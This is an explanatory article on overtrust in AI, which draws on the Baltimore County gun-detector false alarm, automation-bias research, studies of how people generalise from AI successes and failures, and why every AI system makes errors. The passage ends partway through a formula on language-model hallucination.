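# Overtrust in AI: why people treat AI systems as infallible, and how this worsens safety and justice harms

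## What overtrust is and how it is measured

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting a system more than its reliability on the task warrants. Psychologists and engineers began studying it in the 1980s among pilots and control-room operators, and the research now also covers doctors, police officers, office workers and people who ask chatbots about symptoms. Every AI system makes errors, so anyone who treats one as infallible will eventually act on a mistake.

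A false alarm at a school near Baltimore, Maryland, is a small example. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, with a bag of crisps. Omnilert, a program that searches the school district's security camera images for guns, sent an alert about him at 7:04 p.m. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), three officials reviewed the alert and had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it anyway to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct, and at 7:23 the first officer arrived in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner, and they found the crisp bag.

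Blind faith in the software does not fully explain this case, because the principal did not know that human checkers had looked at the image and got it right. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, which on a phone can lead the user to overlook a later message cancelling the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported. It is still a case of overtrust because of the weight that one alert carried. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Given that record, the alert was a reason to take another look, but by the time it reached the officers, it had become a report of a person with a weapon. The students have since sued, and International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that their complaint, which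 no court has yet ruled on, puts the confidence rating on this alert at 90%. Lungu and Johnson, two University of Virginia researchers who have studied how police departments use AI, describe a general pattern in which the software produces a probability and people treat it as a certainty.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude toward a system, while reliance means acting on its output, whatever the person says about trusting it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish both from whether the system deserves trust. Because people form their impressions from limited cues, they can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or fail to trust one that does. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. If a program transcribes speech almost perfectly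 but adds up invoices badly, a user with calibrated trust will trust it more for transcription than for invoices.

Some philosophers argue that genuine trust is a relation between persons that depends on things like good will. Software has none, so on their view people can only rely on AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues accept that this may be right but reply that people still treat AI as something they can trust. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The dispute makes little difference to the harms, because reliance causes them whether or not it counts as trust.

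Few people will say outright that an AI system cannot be wrong, but those who believe it show it by skipping checks they would make on a colleague's work or by explaining away evidence that contradicts the system's output.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of the vocabulary for describing overtrust comes from aviation and industrial control. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, quotes Earl Wiener's 1981 description of complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". A complacent operator monitors a system less because they expect it to work, like a pilot who stops scanning the instruments after an hour of smooth flight on autopilot. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for failures, which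 people do badly, and that operators lose practice in the skills they will need when the machine stops.

Bonnie Muir introduced trust to the study of automation in 1987, drawing on research on trust between people. She predicted that an operator's trust would drop sharply after a failure and recover slowly. John Lee and Neville Moray tested some of her ideas in the early 1990s on a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which participants ran for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. They rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure, with some staying with the automation and others with manual control.

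Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 is an example. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the crew typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer and picked the first match on the list, which was a beacon behind them at Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn towards it and hit a mountain.

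Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley broadened the problem in 1997 by naming two opposite failures, misuse (over-reliance on automation) and disuse (too little use of it). Lee and Katrina See then made matching trust to reliability an explicit design goal in *Trust in automation* (2004), and much current research on AI advice still uses that framework.

### Errors by people and errors by systems

An error of commission is following a system's wrong output, as the Cali crew did. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. Both begin with an error by the system itself. A false positive flags something that is not there, such as the gun at Kenwood High School. A false negative misses something that is there, such as the hidden gun that the same product did not detect before a deadly shooting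 at Antioch High School in January 2025, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*.

Engineers can adjust the confidence score at which the software raises an alert. Lungu and Johnson explain that a lower threshold lets fewer real threats through but causes more false alarms. Omnilert leans towards alarms. In its statement in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the company calls missing a real gun "the worst possible outcome" and describes human review as the safeguard.

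The chance that an alert is correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among the cases examined. In an invented example, one camera image in 100,000 shows a gun, and the software flags 99% of those images and one in 1,000 harmless ones. Out of ten million images, it would flag 99 of the 100 that show guns and about 10,000 that don't. Only about 1% of alerts would be correct, even though the software misjudges only about one image in a thousand. Baltimore County's figure of under 1% is similar, but it counts only alerts that required a call to the police, so it leaves out correct alerts that needed no call, such as one about a guard's holstered pistol.

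### Measuring overtrust

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust. Researchers ask about it directly ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") or use scales with many items. Everett and colleagues note that the scales often include questions such as "Is ChatGPT reliable?", so a score combines people's willingness to rely on the system with their opinion of its performance. A high score is also not evidence of overtrust, because the system may deserve that trust.

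A better test compares a person's estimate of the system's accuracy with its true accuracy. Someone who believes that a system is right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. The test requires a known right answer, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that many of the decisions people now bring to AI do not have one. Its example is a hiker in fog who takes the path that a tool correctly recommends as the shorter, finds no shelter on it when a storm breaks, and slips and hurts their head. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy about distance, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. The paper accepts the measure for well-defined problems. Whether a photograph shows the suspect, or a scan shows a tumour, seems to be such a problem, even if the right answer becomes known only later.

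The most direct evidence of overtrust is behaviour. An experimenter gives people some advice that the experimenter knows is wrong and counts how often they follow it. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an early version in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. About half the photographs contained one. Before answering, each student saw the verdict of a "contrast detector" that was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate, depending on the group. Students answered incorrectly 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right.

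If the students had ignored the detector, the two rates should have been about equal, so the gap shows that it influenced them. That alone does not prove overtrust, because a student who copied a 90% accurate detector on every picture would have been wrong whenever it was, but on only a tenth of the pictures overall. Stronger evidence is that the pattern held at every level of accuracy, including 60%, which is only slightly better than guessing when half the pictures contain a soldier. Dzindolet and colleagues caution that the students heard about the detector's reliability only early on, and that feedback after every picture might have changed the outcome.

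These measures can give opposite results for the same person. Everett and colleagues cite research on people who report trusting a system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. In a cross-cultural preprint, by contrast, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their own judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. One plausible reason is that an attitude is general, whereas a person making a decision has a deadline and an answer already on the screen. A poll showing public distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that people check its outputs. Counts of agreement are also flawed, because a person who agrees with an output may have reached the same answer alone.

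### What people say and whether they check

In March 2026 Quinnipiac University's polling institute asked 1,397 US adults how often they trust information from AI. Only 21% said most or almost all of the time, and 76% said sometimes or hardly ever, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Those shares had barely changed since April 2025, while the share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 81% preferred having medical scans read by a human and AI together rather than by AI alone, even when told that AI could outperform people.

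Employees often use AI output without checking it. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge reflecting tension* reports that 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work and 66% rely on its output without evaluating accuracy. Yet almost half of those who use AI on the job do not trust it, according to *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust* (Desmarais, 2025). Only 30% of Australians think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, the lowest figure of any country in the study (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*), yet 57% had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy (KPMG, 2025). The wording does not specify how often, so someone who skipped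 one check may count the same as someone who never checks.

Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports that 17.4% of AI users always verify AI's answers and about 12% rarely or never do. It also reports that 41% of users said they verify an answer by asking the same tool follow-up questions, which is not an independent check. This is a weaker source because it is a marketing agency's press release, and its sample of 2,127 US adults from Prolific, an online platform that supplies survey participants, leans towards heavy AI users. Only 2.4% of the sample had never used AI to find information, whereas 27% of Quinnipiac's respondents had never used AI at all.

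Records of behaviour do not depend on what people will admit. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a traditional search result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% of the time when none did. Some of that gap may arise because summaries appear more often for questions that need only a short answer. Users also seem to notice a change in their own habits. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed American users of language models, the technology behind chatbots. Of these users, 51% said that they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said that they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers.

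Skipping a check can be sensible when the output is nearly always right or a mistake would do little harm, so it is not always overtrust. These surveys did not compare people's checking habits with the reliability of the tools they used.

### Algorithm aversion and the path to harm

People also make the opposite mistake and reject a system that would serve them better than their own judgement. Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse. It is now usually called algorithm aversion, a term Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015 after finding that people quickly abandon an algorithm once they have seen it err, even when it outperforms a human forecaster. Everett and colleagues add that trust falls fastest when the system fails at something people consider easy.

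The soldier-spotting experiments also produced aversion when the procedure changed. Students gave their own answer before seeing the detector's, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons, at 50 cents for each correct answer in ten random trials. Among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of participants explained that they did not trust the detector as much as themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the reversal to the order of events, since advice that arrives after a judgement cannot replace it. Order may not be the whole explanation, because the two versions also measured different things. One measured answers to single pictures, and the other measured a final choice between two records. Either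 way, whether people rely too much or too little on a machine depends partly on how the task presents its advice.

Harm from overtrust builds up in steps. People see a system do something impressive and conclude that it is generally reliable, more readily if they already hold a "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines hardly ever fail. The system still makes errors, and users have trouble predicting where because its performance is "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes leading systems that excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Wrong answers are often as fluent and confident as right ones, which removes a cue that might have prompted a second look. People then check less carefully, as experiments with professionals and lay people have found, and some errors get through. A patient may receive the wrong treatment,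 a driver may fail to brake, police may arrest someone who was never at the scene, or an agency may demand money from a person who owes none and who then has to persuade officials who presume that the computer is right.

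## How success at some tasks becomes belief in general reliability

A person who watches a chatbot solve a hard maths problem usually concludes that it is good at maths, and so expects it to solve easier problems that they have not seen it try. This reasoning is sound when the solver is a person, because a student who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions. It is less safe with an AI system, which often fails on different problems from the ones people find hard.

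Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for this habit of expecting the same tasks to be easy or hard for an AI as for a person. In one of their examples, ChatGPT passed a business school course in operations management but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Few people have ever had to judge a person who could pass the course but not count the letters.

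### Why the reasoning works for people

Designers of school tests assume that each pupil has some level of ability in a subject and that each question has some level of difficulty. They also assume that more able pupils do at least as well as less able ones on every question, and that everyone does worse as the questions get harder. Under these assumptions, some results are better evidence of a pupil's ability than others.

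In an invented example, a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees the student solve a hard problem. Strong students do that six times as often as weak ones, so the teacher should now be 86% sure that the student is strong. Solving an easy problem would have raised the figure only to 54%. Failing an easy problem would have cut it to 20%, but failing a hard one only to 31%.

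Hard successes and easy failures are therefore the most informative, as long as "hard" and "easy" describe what is hard and easy for whoever is being judged. Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that people get this wrong for AI to some degree, which they call λ (lambda). The difficulty that a person assigns to a task for an AI is

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI.

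When λ is 0, the person judges the AI by its own pattern of strengths, and when λ is 1, they judge it exactly as they would judge a human. Dreyfuss and Raux regard projection as understandable. Predicting what a language model can do is difficult even for experts, so people fall back on what they know about other people, and many AI products look and sound human enough to encourage this.

### What people expected of ChatGPT in maths

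To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international test for pupils from fourth grade to high school. They had adults attempt the problems online and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including those that almost everybody solves.

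Another 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 estimated the same for a randomly chosen person. All of them could earn money for accuracy. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But participants put its chances at around 90% on the easiest problems and around 65% on the hardest, so the same people overtrusted it on easy problems and undertrusted it on hard ones. They would have seemed well calibrated if a survey had asked only for an overall figure. People are probably also least inclined to check answers to easy problems.

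Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their estimate of its chances on a different one. A success raised the estimate more when the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more when the problem was easy for people. Each extra ten points of human difficulty made the rise after a success about 1.6 points larger and the fall after a failure about 0.8 points smaller. How hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, so none of these adjustments made the estimates more accurate. Participants could hardly have known this in advance, but whether they would have learned it from experience matters more.

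### Why people hand over everything or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux had participants play a game with 60 maths problems, half of them easy for people and half hard. For each problem, participants chose whether an AI or a random person would answer, then learned whether the answer was correct. The AI solved 66% of each kind, while people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. At the end, each participant decided once and for all who would answer ten more problems of each kind.

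The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving the AI every problem would yield 13.2, and giving people every problem 10.1. Some participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with a "black box" that the instructions described in neutral terms. Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it every problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box. Fewer people chose the best plan with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

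The groups were small. In an earlier round with 309 participants, fewer people also handed over everything to the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the later round they labelled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school". Handing over everything was also a minor mistake in this game, which lost people about one right answer in 20, because the AI was only somewhat worse than people on the easy problems.

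Dreyfuss and Raux also prove that someone who projects completely, with λ at 1, can never reach an equilibrium with a mixed plan, even when it is the best one. In an equilibrium, a choice looks best given the person's beliefs, and those beliefs best fit the results that the choice produces. For example, a manager might try a mixed plan by giving the AI only the hard problems, of which it solves 66% and the staff solve 23%. The manager assumes that each worker has a single level of ability and that a more able worker does at least as well on every problem. The manager therefore expects the AI to beat the staff on easy problems too, and hands those over. If the AI had done worse than the staff on the hard problems, the same reasoning would have led the manager to stop using it altogether.

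Once the AI does everything, the manager sees it solve only 66% of the easy problems, the same as for the hard ones. This doesn't correct the manager's belief, because the manager judges ability as a single level, and no level fits a worker who does equally well on both. The manager can only choose the level that fits best overall. With the logistic curve that test designers commonly use, the best fit is an AI that solves about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. Both figures are higher than the staff's, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything. Using no AI is also always stable, because a manager who never tries it never sees evidence against a low opinion of it.

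The proof covers only complete projection, but people seem to project partially, since more than half of the participants found the best plan even with Morgan.

### Expecting one general ability across subjects

Some spillover between judgements is natural when all the tasks are maths problems. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) covered four subjects that people regard as different: art history, video games, cities and maths. In the study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models about as accurate in each subject as the human partners, so that differences in skill would not explain differences in the estimates.

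A third of the workers never learned the true scores. They expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than themselves, and another person to score 0.8 points higher. The rest saw the true scores after every set and did most of their learning in the first four to six sets. After all 16, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate human partners. For the less accurate partners, the gap was about 0.2 points. Feedback evidently does a lot to correct inflated expectations, but few people who use a chatbot are regularly told how many of its answers were right.

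The workers also expected an AI's scores in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When the weaker AI partners did worse than expected in the first round, the workers lowered their estimates for all four subjects by similar amounts, even for maths and video games, where their estimates had already been too low.

In this experiment, the true scores were correlated across subjects to a similar degree for the people and the AI systems, but the workers still expected the AI's ability to be more consistent across subjects. This complicates the explanation that human abilities are correlated and AI abilities are not. The workers did recognize that the AI had strengths and weaknesses, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each subject described their estimates better than a model with only one.

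All the AI systems in these experiments are old. Kelly and colleagues ran their study in January 2023, and Dreyfuss and Raux tested a version of ChatGPT from that August. The experiments show how people reasoned then, which could have changed as chatbots became familiar. They cannot show how far people's expectations are from the truth today, because newer models are much more accurate.

A more recent experiment suggests that people still generalize from an AI's performance on one task to its reliability on others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults used a single AI assistant for three unrelated tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.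 Each participant did ten rounds of every task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after each round. For every ten points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next task was three to four points higher.

Some of that link could reflect optimists who rate everything highly, although the researchers' statistical model allowed for stable differences between participants. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers excluded participants' own ratings.

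Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. If someone knows nothing else about a system, its record on one task is some evidence about another. But carry-over was misleading in this experiment because higher accuracy on one task meant lower average accuracy on the other two. An AI that had just been right 90% of the time on pictures would average only 45% on the other tasks, while one that had just been right 30% of the time on grammar would average 75%. Within each task, participants also revised their estimates at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. These beliefs affected what participants did, since those who rated the AI as more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them.

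Because the answers were scripted, the experiment doesn't measure how uneven current models are. However, the *International AI Safety Report* describes leading systems in 2026 as uneven, so people who reason this way can still misjudge them in many cases.

### When a better model leads to worse choices

If people decide where to use a model by generalising from a few of its answers, a more capable model can give them worse results. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study this using what they call the human generalization function, which describes how a person who has seen a model's answer to one question rates its chances of getting another right.

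They illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The calculus model is at least as good as the arithmetic model on every question. A user who tries the arithmetic model soon finds its limits and asks it only arithmetic questions. A user who sees the calculus model solve multivariable problems concludes that it can do any maths, and uses it for all three subjects.

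To use invented numbers, suppose each subject has 100 questions. The arithmetic model answers 100 questions and gets them all right. The calculus model answers 300 and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The calculus model is still the better tool if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. If a wrong answer does more harm, as with a drug dose, this user would be better off with the weaker arithmetic model. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of human choices will make the weaker one perform better in use.

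The researchers collected 18,972 judgements to find out how people generalise. In each, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions. People generalise where they see a connection, and for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change their beliefs about the other at all. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the idea, that any success makes people think a system is generally reliable.

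The connections people see between tasks can still mislead them. Participants who saw a model correctly answer an economics question about income and spending became more confident that it would solve a plain arithmetic problem. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, got the economics question right and the arithmetic problem wrong. It also correctly answered a question about one player's position in a story about a football match, but failed on a nearly identical question about another player.

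Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. A model scored higher when people were confident in answers that turned out right and doubted answers that turned out wrong, and the researchers varied how heavily the wrong answers counted. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. That weighting corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

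The evidence for that ranking is thin. At the strictest setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392, in a comparison based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Nobody had asked people about GPT-4 itself, so the beliefs came from a small language model that the researchers had trained on the survey. The score also adjusts for the number of questions each model gets wrong, and at this setting it mostly reflects how much people would doubt a model on those questions. A low score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 would make more mistakes than a weaker model. The figures imply that people would have given each of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so they were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes, even though it made fewer.

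### The perfect automation schema and the effect of an easy mistake

Some people believe that automation is nearly flawless before they have seen a system do anything. Researchers call this belief the perfect automation schema, and they first used it to explain undertrust rather than overtrust. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the researchers who developed the idea found that people who held the belief more strongly lost more trust after the automation made an error. Someone who expects a machine to be perfect may take one error as a sign that it is broken, but would forgive a slip by a colleague, whom they expect to make occasional mistakes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers this as a possible reason why people often underestimate the reliability of good but imperfect automation.

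Later research divided the schema into high expectations and "all-or-none beliefs", the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two had little correlation, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted a loss of trust after errors. A person can therefore expect a great deal of a system without abandoning it at the first mistake, a combination that probably carries the greater risk of overtrust. Knowing about AI may not protect against high expectations. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy initially expected the assistant to be more accurate.

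The schema also seems to depend on the task. Much of the early work used visual detection, like the search for camouflaged soldiers that Dzindolet and colleagues described. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports experiments on whether the schema extends to AI in a wider range of work. It did not hold in the first experiment, which used a complex categorisation task from a field that had only recently adopted AI. The researchers then chose a task closer to the one that had produced the schema in earlier studies and varied its context. The workers in the study by Kelly and colleagues may have expected so much of AI partly because trivia questions have clear right answers. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that people expect machines to beat humans mainly at such objective tasks.

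Human projection could also explain sudden distrust, even among people who don't expect perfection. If people judge an AI's mistakes as they would a person's, a mistake that no sensible person would make looks like a sign of very low ability. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting but sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat would be as useless as one about brands of baby food, but the baby food answer would seem much stranger because a person might make the first mistake.

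The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey. Some saw mistakes that were reasonable from a human point of view and others saw less reasonable ones, though other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further among people who saw the unreasonable mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%). Most of Dewey's answers are rated highly useful, so parents put off by a strange mistake may have missed good advice. A less obvious risk is that a mistake that looks human does less to warn people when a system really is unreliable.

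Some users blame themselves when an AI system fails. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's web browser. When it did not return what they wanted, the students often blamed their own prompts. The sample was too small to establish how common this is, and all the students came from one university. But people who explain failures this way can experience many of them without losing confidence in the system.

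### What advertised capability adds

Most people hear about a model before they use it, from a product launch, a colleague or a ranking of models by test results. A headline about a model passing a difficult exam describes success at something people find hard, and Dreyfuss and Raux found that such successes raise expectations the most.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) measured how long the effect of such claims lasts. They gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Before starting, each person saw a page that named a model and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from a public leaderboard. For a third of participants, the page described the model they would use. Another third saw a page for a better model, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5, and the rest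 saw a page for a worse one.

Before using the model, people who saw the oversold page rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those who saw the undersold page. Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks: reproducing a picture, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. Both groups' ratings were more accurate afterwards, but a smaller gap remained, even though the people who saw the oversold page were using weaker models on average than the other group.

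The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not on the description. Quality also did not predict how people's opinions of the model changed. Those changes were linked to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The link with expectations is not surprising, since both measures record the same person's opinion of the same model, but Morabito and colleagues argue that the two are distinct enough for the link to be informative. The study covered only one session, so the remaining gap might disappear after weeks of use.

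The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people who thought they had a better model sent more and shorter messages, and the acronyms they submitted were about twice as close to the model's own wording. They may have put less of their own thinking into them. Their acronyms were not measurably worse, but a joke has no right answer, so the experiment does not show whether people who have heard impressive claims about a model are also more likely to accept its factual mistakes.

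## Why every system makes errors

Developers can remove many of an AI system's mistakes with better designs and more training data. Even the best possible system would still make some mistakes, because its inputs do not contain enough information to determine the answer. Other mistakes appear when people use the system on cases unlike those in its training data. Also, a setting that prevents one kind of mistake often causes more of another.

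### Outcomes that the inputs do not settle

Suppose a court uses a program to predict who will reoffend, and 30% of the people with a certain record do. The program has no information that distinguishes these people from each other, so its best prediction is that none of them will reoffend, which is wrong for 30%. Predicting that all of them will reoffend is wrong for 70%. Flagging a random 30% of them matches the number who reoffend but is wrong for 42% on average.

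In general, if an outcome has probability p given everything the system receives, the best yes-or-no prediction is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), meaning whichever of the two is smaller. The lowest error rate that any system can reach with those inputs is the average over all cases:

minimum error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

To extend the invented example, suppose half of all defendants have a 10% chance of reoffending given their records, three in ten have a 30% chance and two in ten have a 60% chance. The lowest possible error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 40%, or 22%. Statisticians call this irreducible error. More training data or a larger model can bring the program's estimates closer to the true probabilities, but they cannot reduce its error rate below 22%.

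Better information can lower the error rate. Suppose a new fact divides the group with a 30% chance of reoffending into a quarter who have a 90% chance and three quarters who have a 10% chance. The error rate for that group falls from 30% to 10%. But a fact that divided the group into halves with chances of 20% and 40% would not prevent any mistakes, because the best prediction for everyone would still be "no".

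OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a program that has to work out pets' birthdays from their photographs. Birthdays are essentially random, so the program would keep making errors however advanced it was.

A program can also report a 30% risk instead of a yes or no, and that figure may be exactly right. But the judge still has to detain or release each person, and without other information, any choice will be wrong for some of them.

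### Cases unlike the training data

Developers usually measure a system's accuracy on new examples similar to those it learned from. The measured accuracy may not apply when the system is used on different kinds of cases, a situation researchers call distribution shift. A program that learned to read car number plates from daytime photographs might score 99% on other daytime photographs but do badly on a wet night, and its user could not tell this from the score.

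*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists distribution shift as one cause of language models' errors. It suggests that some models get the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because it is unlikely to appear in their training data.

Language models may miscount letters because they are poorly suited to the task. They process text in chunks called tokens, so the word "DEEPSEEK" may be split into D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides most of the individual letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Better designs can remove errors like this, so an old model's well-known mistake is poor evidence about a new model.

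Some inputs are unlike the training data because they refer to things that do not exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 language models on 200 invented species names. The instructions allowed the models to answer "NA" for an unknown species, but 33.6% of the 11,399 answers classified the invented species. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Both are small models, so size alone does not explain the difference.

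Facial recognition has a similar problem outside the laboratory. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a web page about a 2026 trial, cites tests that show high accuracy "in controlled environments". According to IT Brief Australia, critics complain that audited data from live police use is often unavailable. Without that data, it is hard to know how well the test results apply to live use.

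### Choosing which errors to make

Many systems, like the gun detector in Baltimore County, raise an alert only when a score passes a chosen threshold. The table shows invented results for a camera that scans 100,000 passers-by, including 100 people the police are looking for.

| Threshold | Wanted people flagged | Wanted people missed | Other people flagged | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
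| Low | 95 | 5 | 200 | 68% |
| Medium | 85 | 15 | 20 | 19% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 2 | 3% |

The medium threshold produces the fewest errors in total, 35 compared with 205 for the low threshold and 42 for the high one. It may still be the wrong choice, because missing a person and raising a false alarm cause different amounts of harm. A system that separated the two groups better could reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to choose its threshold.

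If a false negative does k times as much harm as a false positive, harm is lowest when the user acts on any probability above 1/(1 + k). Suppose the court in the earlier example considers it three times as bad to release someone who reoffends as to detain someone who would not have. It should then detain anyone with a risk above 25%. That includes everyone in the 30% group, so the court would knowingly detain a group in which 70% would not have reoffended. How to weigh the two errors is a value judgement, and it can conflict with treating groups equally if they reoffend at different rates. A user who sees only "high risk" on a screen may think the person will probably reoffend.

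### Why language models make up facts

Language models have an additional problem, because they write their own answers and most questions have many more wrong answers than right ones. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, set out to explain why models would hallucinate even if every statement in their training text were true.

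Their theory concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The result, called a base model, assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. The theory links how often the model writes falsehoods to how well it could recognise them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn from the same kind of text as the training data, and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. If there are E plausible false statements, the model can take this test by marking as true any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

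share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of the test marked wrongly − V/E − δ

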